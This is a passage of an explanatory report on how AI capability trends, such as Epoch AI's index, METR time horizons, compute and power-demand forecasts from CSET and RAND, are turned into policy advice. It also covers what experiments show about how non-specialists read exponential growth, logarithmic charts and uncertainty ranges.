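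Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight types of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code. Progress had sped up on the first three, and the best predictions for them came from separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. These conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data.

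WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that agree are less independent than they look. Epoch AI acknowledges that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The ECI also includes most of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. The evidence for faster progress in those two fields is good, but it doesn't show that progress sped up equally in tasks such as drafting policy or negotiating.

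The faster rate has continued so far. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, at 166. That is about 15 points a year.

### Reading a point on the index

Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves", but a reader who has used both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 can compare other differences with the gap between those models. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher, so a gain of 15 points a year is three quarters of that improvement every year. This is the most practical explanation for a non-specialist, but it is vague. Ho and colleagues note that people's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the index does not measure.

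Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the curve Epoch AI chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each counts as 10 points. With a different S-shaped curve, the last step could count for more or less than the first. Changing the curve could considerably alter the distances between models, though it would probably have little effect on their order. Claims about which model is ahead, such as "Astra is ahead of GPT-5", are therefore safer than claims about the rate of progress, such as "progress has nearly doubled in speed".

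The choice of scale also affects how dramatic progress looks. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gain of 15 points would correspond to about three doublings, or an eightfold increase. An official could see the same year of progress as a steady climb on a chart of the index and as very rapid growth on a chart of time horizons.

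The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Researchers mostly write tests that current models can partly solve, and in recent years many of these have covered mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven new benchmarks that feed into the index. If new benchmarks favor the skills developers are training for, the best models' scores will rise faster than their ability at other work.

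Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight. Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks has four entries for FrontierMath, covering the old and corrected versions of both Tier 4 and the easier tiers, so models tested on both versions are partly scored twice on the same material. The list also still includes SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty tests hold down the scores of the best models. The formula can treat these lower scores as a lack of ability, though the other benchmarks limit the effect.

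Epoch AI says its capability index is stable and predicts results well. Ho and colleagues got very similar results when they varied the minimum number of benchmarks required for each model. Developers may report only their best scores, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Existing index scores can still shift slightly when new data arrive, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together.

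The published intervals indicate the remaining uncertainty. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range of about 7 points equals almost half a year of progress at the recent rate, so small gaps between leading models mean little. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

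The evidence that the index predicts model performance is fairly strong. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single ability score accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in models' scores. Ho and colleagues used the index to predict METR's time horizons, fitting a formula to about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The formula predicts a horizon of 108 minutes for o3, close to METR's original estimate of 110, but only 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of roughly an hour.

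These results show that the index summarizes benchmarks well, but not that it predicts anything outside them, because METR's time horizon is also a test score with the same bias towards software.

Results on real work are much less impressive. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on the ECI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. In the Remote Labor Index, human reviewers judge whether an AI agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. This percentage also depends on the choice of projects, which include architecture, video and animation. But an official can picture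 what it counts more easily than what a score of 166 means.

The general index is also a poor guide to particular dangers. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A model that excels at breaking into computer systems could therefore look unremarkable. Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI that includes many security benchmarks missing from the general index, which makes it a better starting point for an agency concerned about cyberattacks.

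## How RAND and CSET turn trends into policy papers

RAND and CSET do much of the work of estimating what an AI trend costs, how long it can last and what a government could do about it. Officials need this analysis because a chart of training compute doesn't show whether to spend public money on chips or on scholarships. A policy paper starts with a decision that officials face, uses the few relevant measurements, adds assumptions about the future and ends with options or recommendations.

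RAND condenses long reports into research briefs for policymakers and also publishes expert papers, a newsletter and replies to government requests for comment. CSET publishes issue briefs, data briefs and workshop reports, and its staff write opinion pieces and speak at events. A short version can easily omit a condition attached to a figure in the long one.

### CSET's 2022 forecast of a slowdown

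In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how much longer developers could keep increasing training compute at the rate of the previous decade. At the time, a US government task force was considering how a planned National AI Research Resource should support researchers, and providing computing power was one of the options.

The growth rate came from OpenAI, which had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. To estimate what this growth would cost, Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and cost about $450 on chips rented from Google if they ran at full speed. GPT-3's 3,600 petaFLOPS-days would therefore have cost about $1.6 million. On the trendline, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would use just over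 a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser then compared later points on the line with famous public projects.

| Cost of the largest training run would match | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility (a US fusion laboratory) | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
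| The entire US economy | US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would move the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Chip supply would also soon limit the trend. Even on the paper's generous estimate that cloud data centers received 35 million AI chips a year, by December 2025 a single model on the trendline would need all of them for three years. The paper also described an engineering problem, since one copy of a large 2021 model already had to be spread over 280 chips that constantly exchange results.

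CSET's 2022 paper "AI and Compute" concluded that growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models would fall below its trend within two to three years at the latest, though it would probably slow rather than end abruptly. The paper recommended putting more effort into attracting and training talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. It also recommended that the National AI Research Resource teach skills as well as provide chips, and that vetted outside researchers have access to the largest models.

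### What happened to training compute

The 3.4-month trend did break. The table extends it to later models and compares it with the compute estimates that Epoch AI now gives.

| Model | CSET's trendline | Epoch AI's estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ | 6-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 80-fold |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000-fold |

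But training compute kept growing fast. It rose about 1,700-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, doubling every six months. In 2022, Epoch AI had found the same doubling time for the period since deep learning took off, which suggests that growth hardly slowed after 2022. The growth rate the paper borrowed had been too high, and the paper included a sign of this, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline predicted.

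The assumed growth rate affects the projection far more than the price of chips, which CSET tested carefully. If the cost of a training run doubled every six months from GPT-3's actual cost, at constant prices, it would equal US GDP in about 2032. That is six years later than CSET's date, while the most optimistic assumption about chip prices moved that date by only 11 months. At CSET's price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day, training Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, still less than the fusion laboratory.

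One of the paper's side calculations was more accurate. It put the compute needed for GPT-4 at 450,000 petaFLOPS-days or more (3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP), which is within a factor of 2 of Epoch AI's estimate. This may be partly luck, since the paper simply assumed that GPT-4 would have a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3.

Two years later, another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the limits. It thought that "effective" compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, could reach about a million times GPT-4's level within expected cost and hardware limits, with large companies paying for all of it. Epoch AI later estimated that the data available by 2030 would allow training runs of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

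CSET's advice has held up better than its trendline. CSET predicted that future progress would depend more on better algorithms, and reasoning models later matched the performance of models from much larger training runs. Its concern that a few rich companies would control the largest models doesn't depend on a slowdown. Its case for favoring talent over computing power is weaker, because it rested partly on the idea that buying more compute would soon stop working.

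CSET's short versions of the paper sounded more certain than the paper itself. The paper said a slowdown "may have already begun", but CSET's announcement of an event for policymakers said that growth in the largest models' computing needs "is slowing down". CSET's one-paragraph website summary kept the 3.4-month figure and called the trend unsustainable, but gave no date by which a reader could check the claim.

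### RAND's projection of power demand

By 2025, officials were asking whether the United States had enough electricity for AI. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) covered power and permitting, as part of a review of American competitiveness that President Biden had ordered. RAND's Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim addressed the same question in January 2025 in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*.

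They projected how much power capacity AI data centers would need if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. In its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, restates their starting figures of 0.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2020, 4.3 GW in 2023 and about 21 GW in 2025. A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 GW. They projected 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, compared with a capacity of 88 GW for all the world's data centers in 2022. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reprints the two projections.

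By these numbers, demand grew 2.2-fold a year up to 2025 and will grow 1.8-fold a year to 2027 and 1.7-fold a year to 2030, so the projection already allows for some slowing. It is still very sensitive to the growth rate. From RAND's 11 GW in 2024, demand would reach 125 GW in 2030 if it grew 1.5-fold a year, and about 700 GW if it doubled every year.

RAND extrapolated the growth of training compute and estimated that an individual training run could need up to 1 GW at a single site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. The paper's policy conclusions were cautious. RAND wrote that companies that can't get power might build abroad, where the United States would have less control over security. It called for more research into solutions, which "may include" simpler permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centers.

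RAND's summary includes the condition about chip supply, but its list of key findings omits it and states only that demand "could reach" 68 and 327 GW. In February 2025, RAND's newsletter for policy readers repeated the headline figures without the condition. TweakTown's summary calls the figures "predictions". Its headline also describes AI data centers as needing 10 GW *by* 2025, whereas RAND estimated 10 GW of *additional* capacity in that year.

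A table by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) introduces a different mistake by giving the growth from 11 to 68 GW as 618%. The increase is actually 518%, because 68 is 618% *of* 11. An increase of 618% would lead to 79 GW.

### How RAND's figures compare with later ones

Later forecasts are mostly lower, but few measure the same thing. EPRI, the American electric power industry's research institute, wrote *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI. The report covers only the United States, and S&P Global repeats its main figures. The consultancy Bain & Company gives both a global and an American total.

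| Forecast | What it covers | Starting value | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | AI, world | 11 GW in 2024 | 327 GW |
| Bain & Company | Computing, world | | 200 GW |
| Bain & Company | Computing, US | | 100 GW |
| CSIS | AI, US | 4 GW in 2024 | 84 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI, US | 5 GW in 2025 | over 50 GW |

Bain forecasts that the United States will have half of the world total. Half of RAND's 327 GW would be about 164 GW, twice the CSIS figure and about three times EPRI's.

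The International Energy Agency measures annual electricity use, in terawatt-hours (TWh), instead of capacity. According to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*, it expects all data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. Even if data centers ran only AI, RAND's 327 GW of capacity would have to run at less than a third of its maximum on average to stay within that total, so the two organizations expect different amounts of growth.

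One year of results is available to check RAND's projection, which had capacity nearly doubling in 2025, from 11 to 21 GW. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% that year. The comparison is imperfect because use can lag behind capacity while new sites fill up, but it is some evidence that RAND's growth rate is too high. The IEA also found that shortages of advanced chips and energy equipment had worsened.

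London Economics International (2025) makes a related point about chips in its critique of other American forecasts. Meeting those forecasts would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, according to CIO Dive's report on the study, which the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned. The study argues that utilities count some projects more than once because data center developers request grid connections in several places for the same project. RAND avoids this double counting by starting from chips, but its result depends on whether factories can make enough of them. Forecasts have also been too low. EPRI recently raised its estimate for 2030 by 55 to 65%, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm.

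RAND's figures for single training runs look better. Its 8 GW for 2030 is within the 4 to 16 GW that Epoch AI expects the largest run to need that year. Power demand grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, much more slowly than training compute, because chips are becoming more efficient and runs are getting longer. RAND's 1 GW for 2028 may be too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019, reaching 300 MW in March 2025. At that rate, a 1 GW system would arrive around the end of 2026. Anthropic expects training sites of 5 GW in 2028, though it made that forecast while asking the government to make such sites easier to build.

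RAND's 327 GW is therefore best used as a calculation of what continued exponential growth would require, and is a poor basis for ordering power plants. Faster permits would be useful whether demand reached 50 GW or 300, but plants built for demand that never comes would still have to be paid for. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for clean energy, warns of overbuilding and higher utility bills for this reason in *Data Center Power Play* (2026). Local figures also matter more to most regulators than a world total. *AI for AI* (2026) cites a forecast by the operator of Texas's main grid that data centers for AI and cryptocurrency will add 33 GW of demand by 2031, compared with a record peak of 91 GW for all users.

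RAND's advice became firmer quite quickly. In March 2025, *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) named the highest-priority steps to increase energy capacity, in response to a government request for ideas for its AI action plan. All three researchers who wrote the January projection worked on this response. Later that year, an expert paper, *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025), listed 66 barriers to supplying more power.

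By 2026, RAND was mainly studying where the power for AI would come from. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranked two sites in Texas and one in Missouri highest. Its summary treats the surge in demand, which RAND had earlier presented as conditional, as a fact to plan for. RAND is more careful about supply. *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimates that reforms could free 92 to 297 GW by 2030 and presents this as a range rather than a forecast.

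### CSET on AI that builds AI

A growth rate is less useful when experts disagree about what would follow from it. CSET faced this problem in July 2025, when it brought together people from AI companies, government and universities to discuss how far AI could automate AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*.

They describe four ways automation could proceed. In one, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, until progress becomes explosive. In another, the improvements get too small to keep the process going. In the other two, people stay involved, either because some tasks resist automation or because progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do. Tasks that resist automation can sharply limit the overall speedup. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes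 55% as long as before. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast.

Measurements may not settle which of these views is right. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics see a lasting limit, while others blame poor software and expect a quick fix. If AI automates more tasks, skeptics can answer that those were the easy ones. The workshop participants still agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and that governments should prepare for them now.

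The report includes METR's time horizon among its indicators and marks it as especially valuable and easy to collect. It says the fairly steady trend makes the measure "unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts", but gives no horizon or doubling time. METR's later revisions therefore didn't make the report outdated, but a shortage of long tasks soon made the measure less useful for forecasting than the report had suggested. The report also warns that tests contain too few "messy" tasks. It says that automating AI research will probably require systems that *reliably* complete tasks of several months, but its main text doesn't mention that METR's usual horizon assumes a 50% success rate. An official who compared METR's headline number with that requirement could easily think AI was much closer to meeting it than it is.

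The report uses Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers, which it calls a small, qualitative study, to break the researchers' work into six kinds of task. It combines sources like this with signs from inside companies, such as how large a task they hand over to AI and how long they use a model before releasing it. Companies decide what to publish about these signs.

The participants did not settle on strong recommendations, so the report offers options and discusses their drawbacks. For example, governments could require companies to disclose key indicators, but strict rules might get lawyers involved and end the informal sharing that some officials find useful. Other options include protection for whistleblowers and rules for models that companies use only internally. The report also says that computing power could become a crucial strategic resource if AI research is highly automated,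 which differs in emphasis from CSET's 2022 advice to favor talent.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) was more prescriptive, making 23 recommendations in its August 2026 report on the same subject. By then, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research, and officials needed proposals they could accept or reject.

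### Advice and data without advice

Epoch AI does not take this step. It says on its *Funders* page that it does not lobby, advocate or make policy recommendations, though it consults for bodies such as the EU AI Office. As an example, it says it might point out that lawmakers will have to raise a compute threshold to keep the number of affected developers small, but would not say whether they should raise it.

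This lets people who disagree about policy use the same numbers. A legislator who wants to regulate only a few companies and one who wants to regulate many both need to know how many models were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the organization that counted the models also campaigned for a higher threshold, the legislator who wants to regulate many companies would have a reason to doubt the count.

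But choosing which consequence to point out also takes judgment. Epoch AI's example addresses the concern of someone who wants to keep the rules narrow, while someone worried about dangerous models below the threshold would start with how many the law misses. If Epoch AI doesn't explain what its figures mean for a decision, officials will get the explanation from someone else, perhaps a company with a product to sell.

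A policy paper turns trend data into recommendations and, at its best, shows the steps. Lohn and Musser published their calculations and gave dates, so anyone can now see that their growth rate was wrong and which recommendations depended on it. People may keep following a recommendation after the growth rate behind it is out of date, so an official who reads an older paper should look up the current rate in Epoch AI's data and check whether the recommendation still follows.

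## How non-specialists read growth charts and uncertain numbers

Policy papers usually present growth rates to officials as a line on a chart or a sentence such as "compute grows 5 times a year". Researchers have run experiments on how people read both, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers printed growth charts every day.

### Growth rates in words

People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they imagine the quantity rising by about the same amount in each period. Researchers have documented this "exponential growth bias" since the 1970s, even among people with an advanced education in mathematics, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the evidence. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential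 coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses formed an almost straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Those days had already passed, so the bias affects more than forecasts.

Rewording a question can remove much of the bias. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. In the scenario, 974 people have a disease, and the number grows by 26% a day, equivalent to doubling every three days, to reach about 1 million after 30 days. Each student saw one of four versions of the question and answered without a calculator.

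| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | about 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | about 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

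Some students may have guessed a month. But in a slower scenario, where the correct answer was 80 days, the median answer was still 80 days with doubling times and 90 with a daily rate. With a doubling time, students can solve the problem by counting doublings. Going from 1,000 to 1 million takes ten doublings, which at three days each is 30 days.

The students also misjudged what a policy could achieve. Among those who saw daily rates, 94% underestimated how many cases they could avoid by slowing the disease, while only 36% of those who saw doubling times underestimated how much time the country would gain.

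METR already describes its trend as a doubling time, which is the easier form. Epoch AI's "5 times a year" would be easier to use as "doubles about every five months". Saying when something will happen would help more. At that rate, a training run ten times larger than today's largest would arrive in about 17 months, which is probably easier to plan around than 125-fold growth in three years.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

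AI trend charts often have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths. Half of the participants saw it on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. The researchers describe the experiment in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020) and in a blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020).

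When asked which of two periods had the larger increase in deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Many people evidently took a flatter curve to mean fewer new deaths. Some may also have remembered the answer from the news, since the gap was even larger when the question was about an invented infection. Romano and colleagues' regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered that question correctly.

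The participants also predicted the total number of deaths a week later, which turned out to be 54,256. The linear group's predictions averaged 63,429 and the logarithmic group's averaged 71,250, though both groups were about equally confident. Romano and colleagues concluded that the media and policymakers should use linear charts, or at least show both linear and logarithmic ones.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found the opposite for predictions. They explained linear and logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated the growth most on linear charts whose axis went up to 10,000, where the cases so far looked negligible. They did much better with logarithmic charts, where how high the axis went made no difference.

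Different growth rates may explain the disagreement. American deaths rose by only about 5% a day in the week that Romano's participants had to predict, so extending the linear curve by eye gave a fairly accurate answer. Hutzler's epidemics still grew by at least 22% a day, or about sevenfold in ten days. A year of growth in training compute or time horizons is closer to Hutzler's case, so an official forecasting a year ahead would probably do better with a logarithmic chart.

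*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of task on 95 Lithuanian students, about half studying languages and half computer science. The charts showed invented COVID-19 case numbers for three countries.

| Task | Correct with linear chart | Correct with logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
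| Say when cases increased more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path another would follow | 60% | 96% |

Students who misread the logarithmic scale often took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500, when it was about 300. When students predicted the number of cases, those with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. The overestimates may be smaller on AI charts, because their points are scattered. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, varied the amount of scatter in a test of 521 people. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that the overestimates appeared with clean curves rather than noisy data.

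The computer scientists did no better than the language students at first, so a technical degree does not guarantee that an official will read these charts correctly. After two slides of explanation, the computer scientists' success rate at reading a value from the logarithmic chart rose from 35% to 89%, while the language students' rose only from 50% to 58%. It is unclear how much of this improvement was due to learning, because the second set of charts had more labels and gridlines, and the questions and data were repeated.

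The evidence that a chart's scale changes what people want governments to do is much weaker. Romano and colleagues report that people shown the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer. But when the two groups were compared directly, no difference in attitudes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The differences became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including whether people had understood the charts. The scale had affected that understanding, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can create a false difference between the groups.

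*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey in which 2,500 Canadians saw a linear chart of COVID-19 cases, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups gave almost the same answers about whether they supported staying at home and when they expected to return to work. This may be because Canadians had already made up their minds or had seen plenty of such charts. Many officials have not made up their minds about AI trends or seen many charts of them, so a chart could influence them more.

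### Ranges and trust

An organization might leave out a confidence interval because it fears the interval will make the number look unreliable. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

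Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and barely changed trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The word "estimated" had no measurable effect on trust, but it also didn't make people see the number as uncertain.

The researchers then ran a test on the live *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions about it. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

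METR's intervals are far wider than the one on the BBC website, but another of the experiments used a similarly wide range. Participants were told that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, as in METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range hardly affected trust when people also saw the central figure, but trust fell when they saw only the range. So METR and the organizations that quote it can probably print "12 hours (5 to 66)" without losing much credibility.

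Readers who see a range may not grasp how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, it did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Officials may need the width explained, for instance that if time horizons double every 131 days, they take about 16 months to grow from the bottom of METR's interval to the top.

These experiments concerned facts about the past and present, and people may react differently to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. A time horizon measures an existing model, so the unemployment experiments are a reasonable guide to how people will react to it. RAND's projection of power demand in 2030 is more like the forecast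 of deaths.

### No direct test with officials

No published experiment appears to have tested what officials, legislators or their staff understand when they see AI capability charts, benchmark scores or demonstrations. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes the closest one, a field experiment on US state legislators. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some gave factual information with fact sheets, and others only introduced the think tank.

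Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the introduction alone, and the factual emails worked about equally well. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for or attending a webinar, so it didn't measure whether legislators understood the numbers in a fact sheet.

The epidemic experiments may make AI charts look easier to read than they are. Most people understand a count of deaths, but a FLOP or a point on Epoch AI's index means little to them. A reader could correctly answer every question about the shape of an AI chart and still not know what the systems can do. People also find out within days if they have misjudged an epidemic. An official who underestimates an AI trend with a seven-month doubling time might not notice the mistake for a year or more, and by then a budget or a law could depend on it.

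### Specialists' forecasts

People who follow AI closely also find its growth hard to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours.

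| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for an 8-hour horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. One noisy measurement can't show that the experts' forecast was too low, but their forecast left very little room for further progress in those months.

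The experts' short-term forecast allowed for compounding, but it resembles an extrapolation of an older, slower rate. Going from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours at the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper. METR's trend line since 2023, which doubles every 131 days, would have given nearly 6 hours.

The panelists' longer forecast is harder to explain. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, more than two years before the experts' median. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is roughly when a straight line through 1.5 and 3.5 hours would reach 8 hours. This resembles exponential growth bias, but panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or may have doubted that METR could measure such long horizons.

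### One chart drawn three ways

Suppose a ministry wants to show its staff how AI agents have improved at software work, and the agents' 50% time horizon doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year.

| Year | Time horizon | Example of a task that takes a person this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | Correct the formulas in a budget spreadsheet |
| 2 | 1 hour | Write a program that merges two address lists |
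| 3 | 4 hours | Build an online form that saves its answers in a database |
| 4 | 16 hours | Rewrite and test a small office's booking system |

If the trend continues, the horizon in year 5 will be 64 hours.

On a linear chart, the first two points are close to the bottom and the fourth is far above the rest. Readers can easily see that the last year added 12 hours and the year before only 3. But they may think progress suddenly sped up in year 4, although the growth rate never changed. Extending the last segment of the line gives 28 hours for year 5, or 44% of the correct value. Real readers might do about as badly. In the experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, the average prediction from a linear chart was 44% of the correct number among language students and 65% among computer scientists.

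A logarithmic chart turns the same data into a straight line, so readers can use a ruler to place year 5 correctly. Its value is harder to read, because the point is about four fifths of the way from the 10-hour mark to the 100-hour mark, which someone used to ordinary scales would read as 83 hours instead of 64. Readers may also believe that every year brought the same improvement, as 52% of the Lithuanian students with logarithmic charts did in a similar question. The horizon grew by 45 minutes from year 1 to year 2 and by 12 hours from year 3 to year 4.

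The table of tasks gives the clearest idea of what agents can do, but its rows are evenly spaced, so readers see the growth only if they compare the times. The table could also lead readers to expect that an agent will rewrite any small booking system, though agents succeed at such tasks only about half the time and may always fail at some. No experiment appears to have compared a table like this with a chart, so its advantage is plausible but untested.

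The ministry could combine the three in a logarithmic chart with example tasks beside the axis and a sentence about timing, such as "In about eight months at this rate, agents will reach tasks that take people a 40-hour working week." That sentence gives readers the kind of information Schonger and Sele's students handled best. But it doesn't make the trend any more likely to continue, as the failure of CSET's 2022 projection shows.

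## How official documents restate the figures

A ministry can draw its own chart and choose what to print beside it, but officials more often restate a research organization's figure in a sentence of their own. Colleagues who never see the original then rely on that sentence.

### Briefings, consultations and digests

Some officials hear the figures from the people who produced them. In 2025, Epoch AI briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference on AI. It also briefed Capitol Hill staff and the British government's AI directorate, and took no payment for any of these briefings. At a briefing, an official can ask what a number covers. But briefings rarely leave a public record, so outsiders can't check what the officials heard or how they used it.

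Governments also pay for research and advice. Epoch AI counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and its clients included the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Digests can reach far more officials than the studies they summarize. Two prominent examples are Stanford's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of scientists summarizes published research for governments. A digest saves a ministry from comparing hundreds of studies, but its officials then read another author's account of the measurements. The AI Index commissioned data insights from Epoch AI in 2025, so a government report that credits Stanford may be repeating an Epoch AI figure.

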